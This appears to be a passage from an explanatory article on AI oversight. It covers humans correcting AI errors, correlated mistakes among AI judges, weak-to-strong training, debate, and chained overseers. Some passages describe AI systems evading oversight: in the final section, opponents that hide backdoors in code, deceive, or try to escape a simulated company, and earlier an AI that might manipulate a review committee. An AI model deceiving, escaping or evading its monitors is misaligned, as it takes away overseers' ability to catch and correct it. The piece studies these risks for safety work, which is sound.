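The researchers couldn't get better answers by combining the people's answers with Sonnet's. When exactly one of the two was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time, so an overseer needs some sign of when to side with the people instead. Sonnet's stated confidence was a weak sign. Given one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time. Across 260 set-ups, combined accuracy averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was more accurate alone, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after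 seeing the results.

People with AI help were also worse at correcting the AI. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% after seeing up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. With a version of the subtask method that used Gemini, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions Gemini got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also made fewer mistakes where the AI was right. An organization that tracked only average accuracy would not notice that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers didn't assign people to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

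### When the doctor has seen something else

In these experiments, people mostly worked from the same material as the AI. A doctor often has more information than the AI, because she can talk to the patient.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to detect information that people have and an algorithm lacks, and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whom to admit to the hospital, a decision that could also be based on a standard risk score calculated from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse.

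The doctors were right about whether to admit a patient 55% of the time, judged by whether the patient turned out to need hospital care. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who were being cautious. They sent home about 1% of the patients who needed care, while that cutoff would have sent home 27%.

To test whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine facts, the researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. They then calculated how swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would change the number of mistakes. If the doctors had no extra information, a swap would be as likely to remove a mistake as to add one. Swapping changed the number in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it added mistakes. The doctors were less accurate than the score, but they had evidently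 noticed something it left out.

The doctors' extra knowledge may come partly from asking about blood-thinning medication, which makes bleeding more dangerous. The score doesn't include this medication, and the patient's records may not mention it. However, admission may itself have affected the outcome, since an urgent procedure in the hospital counted as a sign that the patient had needed care. The test also compares what doctors know with only nine facts about each patient, and an AI that could read the full record or question the patient might know everything the doctors did.

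In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without the patient's history, and with or without predictions from an AI that had seen only the X-ray. The history can matter because a dark or cloudy patch can mean different things depending on whether the patient has had a cough. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists who had read both the X-rays and the histories.

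The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' standard. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the standard. Confident predictions that a disease was absent made the radiologists' estimates more accurate, while uncertain predictions made them less accurate. Yet a formula that combined the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone.

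### Why useful information gets lost

A perfect reasoner can't do worse on average by seeing an extra prediction, so the radiologists must have been using the AI's predictions badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist updates with

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds from her own information).

For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and she measures the strength of the AI's evidence by what it adds to what she already knows. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as unrelated even though both came from the same X-ray.

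Suppose a disease has even odds before anyone looks at the X-ray. A shadow on the image makes the odds four times higher, and the patient's history makes them four times lower, so a radiologist who knows both is at 50%. The AI has access only to the shadow and predicts 80%. Its prediction adds no information she lacks, so she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice and moves to 80%, which cancels the effect of the history. If she treats it as separate evidence but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she ends up at 67%.

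If the AI had instead found equally strong evidence that she had missed, 80% would be correct, and giving the AI half weight would leave her estimate too low. Like the patient whose two doctors both say "1%", she can't tell from the number alone how much of the evidence is new. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight can only reduce the benefit of its help, while counting shared evidence twice can make the help harmful. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

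Another solution is to collect the judgments separately and combine them afterward. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 human and AI diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different errors that partly canceled out. Pooling may have worked better here partly because the people were medical professionals, whereas the studies across many tasks recruited the public.

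In hospitals, doctors usually see the AI's output before they decide. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change. The drop could mean that the radiologists learned when the AI is reliable, or that they stopped looking as hard for its mistakes.

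### Specialists who can only rule answers out

People can also have useful knowledge about a question they can't answer. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from judgments like this.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. Suppose the specialist says no. If the AI's answer is right, it can't be the one the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being that one, because the choice of specialist was random. Let q be the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer.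 Its accuracy is then

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four possible diagnoses, and specialists have ruled one out in each of 1,000 cases. The AI gave the ruled-out diagnosis in 100 of them, so q is 0.90. Each error the specialists caught stands for three errors in total, so the AI was wrong in about 300 cases, and

A = 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70.

No one had to know the correct diagnosis in any of these cases, but the estimate is less precise as a result. At this level of accuracy, the overseer needs about 386 ruled-out answers to match the precision of 100 correct ones.

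The formula also assumes that specialists don't rule out correct answers. If they ruled out the correct diagnosis 10% of the times they were asked about it, the estimate in this example would fall from 70% to about 64%. The formula estimates overall accuracy, so it doesn't identify most of the wrong answers. An overseer with only one AI to test could instead send each of its answers to a specialist in the relevant field. But judgments from randomly chosen specialists can be reused to test any other AI, or to guide the automated design of a better one, as Yin and colleagues also did.

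### Are values something only people know?

Jain and colleagues argue that human preferences are one area where people are by definition more accurate than AI. For something to be a human value, people have to hold it. Values also change, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the same person may give different answers depending on how someone phrases the question or what she has been reading. On this view, an AI should learn an account of human values that allows for such inconsistency instead of deferring to whatever people say at the time. A capable enough AI could also predict what a committee reviewing its plans would decide, since the committee is a physical system. If its predictions were accurate, the AI would learn nothing from the actual meeting. The meeting could even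 be risky, because the AI could try to manipulate the people in it.

The usual reply is that people would have to check the predictions before anyone could rely on them. If an AI correctly predicted 300 randomly chosen answers in a row, its error rate on questions of that kind would probably be below 1%. But that result would be little evidence of its accuracy on kinds of questions no one had thought to ask. People would also have to repeat the check as their values changed.

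Both sides can be right, because a person can be the source of a fact without being the only one who knows it. A woman's favorite restaurant is whichever one she prefers, but her husband may be able to name it every time. Her knowledge of her preference is then nested in his, even though she has the final say on whether he is right. Likewise, her preference is private information to an AI only if the AI couldn't already predict her answer. A language model couldn't have predicted the arbitrary taste for poems about the sun that researchers invented to test it, but an AI can probably predict that most people don't want to be robbed. In a new situation, she may not have a preference until someone asks, so until then there is nothing for her or the AI to know.

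### What better AI leaves for people

AI already outperformed people on most of the tasks in these studies. Even GPT-5-mini, a small model, beat the public on eight of the nine question sets that Xu and colleagues used. As AI becomes more accurate, people will have fewer mistakes to correct.

Making an AI more accurate wouldn't by itself make people's knowledge nested in the AI's, but it would make any extra knowledge they have harder to use. Suppose the people in the study by Shi and colleagues reviewed an AI that was right 98% of the time instead of 65%, and were still right on 37% of its errors and wrong on 24% of its correct answers. When only the person or only the AI was right, it would be the AI about 97% of the time, up from 55%. An overseer who overrode this AI whenever she disagreed with it would nearly always be wrong. She would need a better reason than her own disagreement, such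 as information from a client's phone call that the AI didn't have.

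## Does it help if the overseer is an AI with different knowledge?

AI systems now do much of the work of supervising other AI systems. They grade answers, label training data and watch agents as they act. But an AI overseer has usually learned from much the same text as the system it oversees. If the two have the same gaps in their knowledge, the overseer will approve the mistakes that result from those gaps.

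### Measuring how alike two models are

The share of questions on which two models agree is a poor measure of how alike they are, because accurate models agree on everything they both get right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore count only the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain. Their measure is

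κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both pick the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A κ of zero would mean they agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy. κ counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas an older measure counted them as agreement. κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

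### Judges that share the mistakes they grade

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge 39 models' answers to hard questions in 14 subjects, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

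For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains why a judge that relies on its own knowledge misjudges the accuracy of other models. The judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when it would have got the question wrong. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones. This is a problem for oversight, where the judge is often the weaker model.

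*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favored their own model family in all four families it tested. Using a judge from another company avoids that bias, but models from different companies can also be alike.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models.

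Shared mistakes reduce the value of asking several judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to choose the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Across a wider group of leading models, those from different companies shared errors about as much as three versions of Google's Gemini did.

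Other papers report similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

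Faulty answer keys could explain some of the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose three judges make unrelated mistakes and are each right 97% of the time, but the key is wrong in 5% of cases. The judges would nearly always be marked wrong in those cases, so their measured accuracy would be about 92% and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels, which barely changed the correlation. But they used weaker judges, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect. They say their experiment doesn't identify why the leading models share errors.

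Weaker models made different mistakes from the leading ones. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% to their 68.0%. An overseer with different knowledge is therefore most useful when it is not much less accurate than the other judges.

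### Learning from a weaker overseer

An overseer can also shape a system by supplying the labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested at OpenAI whether a strong model could learn from a weak one without copying its mistakes. A small model, standing in for a human overseer, learned a task from correct answers and then labeled new examples. A much larger model trained on those labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do, and measured

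gap recovered = (student − overseer) / (best possible − overseer).

If the overseer is right 60% of the time, a student trained by the overseer is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct answers is right 90% of the time, then the overseer's student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. The figure rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even those that contradicted the labels. On predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging for oversight, because people's preferences are one of the things a human overseer is supposed to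 supply.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already knows how to do the task and the labels only bring that knowledge out. If so, the overseer's knowledge is nested in the student's, except for knowing which task to do. They also warn that their experiments may be too easy. A future model will probably be good at predicting human judgments, so it could become the human simulator from the diamond vault example, learning to imitate human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 learned to imitate a small model's.

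Goel and colleagues found evidence that a weak overseer can also add knowledge. They used 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 of the same tasks. The less alike the overseer and the student were, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35.

They then looked at questions that the overseer got right and the student got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the student was trained on the overseer's labels instead, it got 42.2% of these right. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the overseer. However, these tasks usually have only two possible answers, and two training runs of the same model can differ, so the student would have got some of them right anyway.

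Students started with 75.1% accuracy. Training on the overseer's labels raised this by 7.4 points, and training on correct answers raised it by 11.2. Counting a question as correct if either the overseer or the student trained on correct answers got it right would give a gain of 14.1 points. So the overseer was right on about 3% of questions that this student got wrong. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, but the rest suggest that the two models' knowledge was overlapping rather than nested, even though one model was much weaker.

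### When disagreement is a good sign

A student that improves on its overseer must disagree with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ overseer's error − disagreement between them,

where each quantity is an average squared difference. If the overseer's error is 0.10 and the trained student still differs from the overseer's labels by 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

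The proof treats training as a search for the rule closest to the overseer's labels among all the rules the student can express. If the true rule is one of these, the overseer is like a person standing in a room, the student is like the nearest point on a wall, and the true rule is like another point on that wall. The three form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

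The result also requires that if the student can express two rules, it can express any mixture of them. This holds if training adjusts only the student's last layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar result for classification, but training has to measure the difference between the two models in the opposite direction from usual.

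The theorem assumes that the student can express the true rule, so it doesn't cover an overseer that can recognize something the student can't. The student might disagree with such an overseer about that thing and be wrong. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the two roles so that the more capable model supplied the labels. Disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. Developers who see only that a student disagrees with its overseer can't tell whether the student has gained or lost accuracy.

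A student can also benefit from an overseer that works differently, even if the overseer knows nothing the student lacks. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overseer that identifies cars by their design and a student that identifies them by their logos. The overseer learned from a limited number of imperfect examples, so it makes some mistakes about design. These mistakes have almost nothing to do with logos, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples. If the two models used the same features, the student would inherit the mistakes. If a tenth of the overseer's features overlap with the student's, the student keeps only about a tenth of this kind of error, given enough examples.

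### A geometric model of pooled knowledge

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) asks how much two AI debaters can gain from knowing different things. Young represents possible answers as points in a high-dimensional space, and what makes an answer good as a single direction in that space. Each debater's knowledge is a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and the debater can give only answers that lie in it.

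Let K be the best score that the better debater can reach alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let η be the value of the other debater's private knowledge, meaning the part of the good direction that only the other debater's subspace adds. The two parts are at right angles, so the best pooled score is √(K² + η²), and the gain is

√(K² + η²) − K.

In a three-dimensional example, the dimensions could stand for general programming, databases and security. Both debaters know general programming, but only Alice knows databases and only Bob knows security. The question depends equally on databases and security, so each debater alone scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is also the value of η here. Pooling their knowledge raises the score to 1, a gain of 0.29.

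Small amounts of private knowledge add very little. If K is 0.7, a private value of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.007, while a private value of 0.7 gives 0.29. If the debaters know exactly the same things, η and the gain are both zero. This happens when two copies of one model debate each other, a setup OpenAI suggested in 2018.

Competition can stop the debaters from pooling what they know. Suppose the joint score is 1 if both contribute their private knowledge, 0.71 if both argue only for their own answers, and 0.5 if just one contributes. Alice moves first, and each debater's payoff is the joint score plus a bonus if it argues only for its own answer.

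- With a bonus of 0.2, Alice gets 1 by contributing, because Bob will then contribute too. She would get 0.91 by holding back, so both contribute.
- With a bonus of 0.4, Alice gets 1 by contributing and 1.11 by holding back. She holds back, Bob does the same, and the joint score falls to 0.71. Bob would have contributed if she had.

The threshold is 0.29, exactly what the debaters gain by pooling their knowledge. Training that rewards winning more strongly than this would eliminate the benefit of having debaters with different knowledge. But debate needs a reward for winning, because that reward gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

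### How far the model can be trusted

The formula describes the value of pooling knowledge, and it would be the same for any procedure that pools knowledge fully. Young assumes that debate does so and that the judge scores every answer perfectly. The formula therefore measures only what the debaters can discover, not what a judge can learn from them. This is why Young's model predicts no gain from a debate between copies, although in the study by Khan and colleagues such debates helped judges who hadn't read the story.

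The formula also assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The software patch from the first section doesn't meet this assumption, because whether the patch breaks depends on whether two versions match. Young drops the assumption for one example, in which a good answer needs something from each debater and neither can score above zero alone. The formula therefore doesn't cover complementary knowledge of this kind, where pooling matters most.

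Young also uses the model to explain why similar AI systems make poor overseers of each other. The explanation works only if the good direction lines up equally well with both debaters' knowledge. Otherwise, even nearly identical debaters could gain a great deal. Two lines that meet at one degree still define a plane, so two debaters who each score at most 0.02 alone could score 1 together. Real models probably couldn't do this, since they would have to magnify a tiny difference between them without magnifying their errors.

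The model also has a category for one-sided knowledge, in which one debater knows of a better answer and the other doesn't. But Young illustrates it with the three-dimensional example, where each debater has private knowledge, so their knowledge overlaps rather than being nested. If Bob knew everything Alice knew and more, the pooled score would equal Bob's score and the gain would be zero. Debate could still help an overseer who didn't know that Bob was better informed. The formula leaves out this benefit because it compares debate with the better debater, as if the overseer already knew which one that was.

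Young suggests that this kind of debate would be most natural between models with further training in different subjects, such as medicine and law. An experiment could measure whether two such models gain more from debating each other than two copies of either one do.

### Chains of overseers

If a weak model can't oversee a very strong one, it might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight. "Nested" here refers to the chain of models, not to one model's knowledge containing another's.

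They estimated how well such chains would work from four games between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 1 game in 11. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds with the best number of steps when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

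| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group find the player secretly working against it | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

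Every step has to succeed, so a longer chain helps only if it makes each step much easier. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability would each win half of their games. If the opponent is 400 Elo points stronger, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points raises the success rate of each step to 24%, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer an 800-point advantage at equal ability, a single step across a gap of 1,000 points succeeds 24% of the time, and a chain of six equal steps succeeds 86% of the time. Developers should therefore look for forms of oversight that favor the overseer before they add more steps.

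Burns and colleagues had tried a similar chain in their training experiments, with two models sized between the weakest and the strongest. The chain improved results on chess puzzles, made little difference on language tasks and did not help with predicting people's preferences.

The estimates by Engels and colleagues assume that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Models in a real chain would probably share much of their training data, so if the first overseer misses a flaw, all the others might miss it too. The AI opponents were also following instructions to deceive, and models that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

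An Elo rating puts every model on a single scale, so it can't represent an overseer that is weaker overall but knows something the stronger model doesn't. In the games Mafia and Backdoor Code, the overseer's AI opponent has the extra knowledge, because it knows who the traitor is in Mafia and where the malicious code is in Backdoor Code. Developers could give each overseer in a chain some private information, such as which files in a test are planted. This would be a more dependable way to give overseers different knowledge than choosing a model from another company, but these games don't show how much it would raise the success rates.
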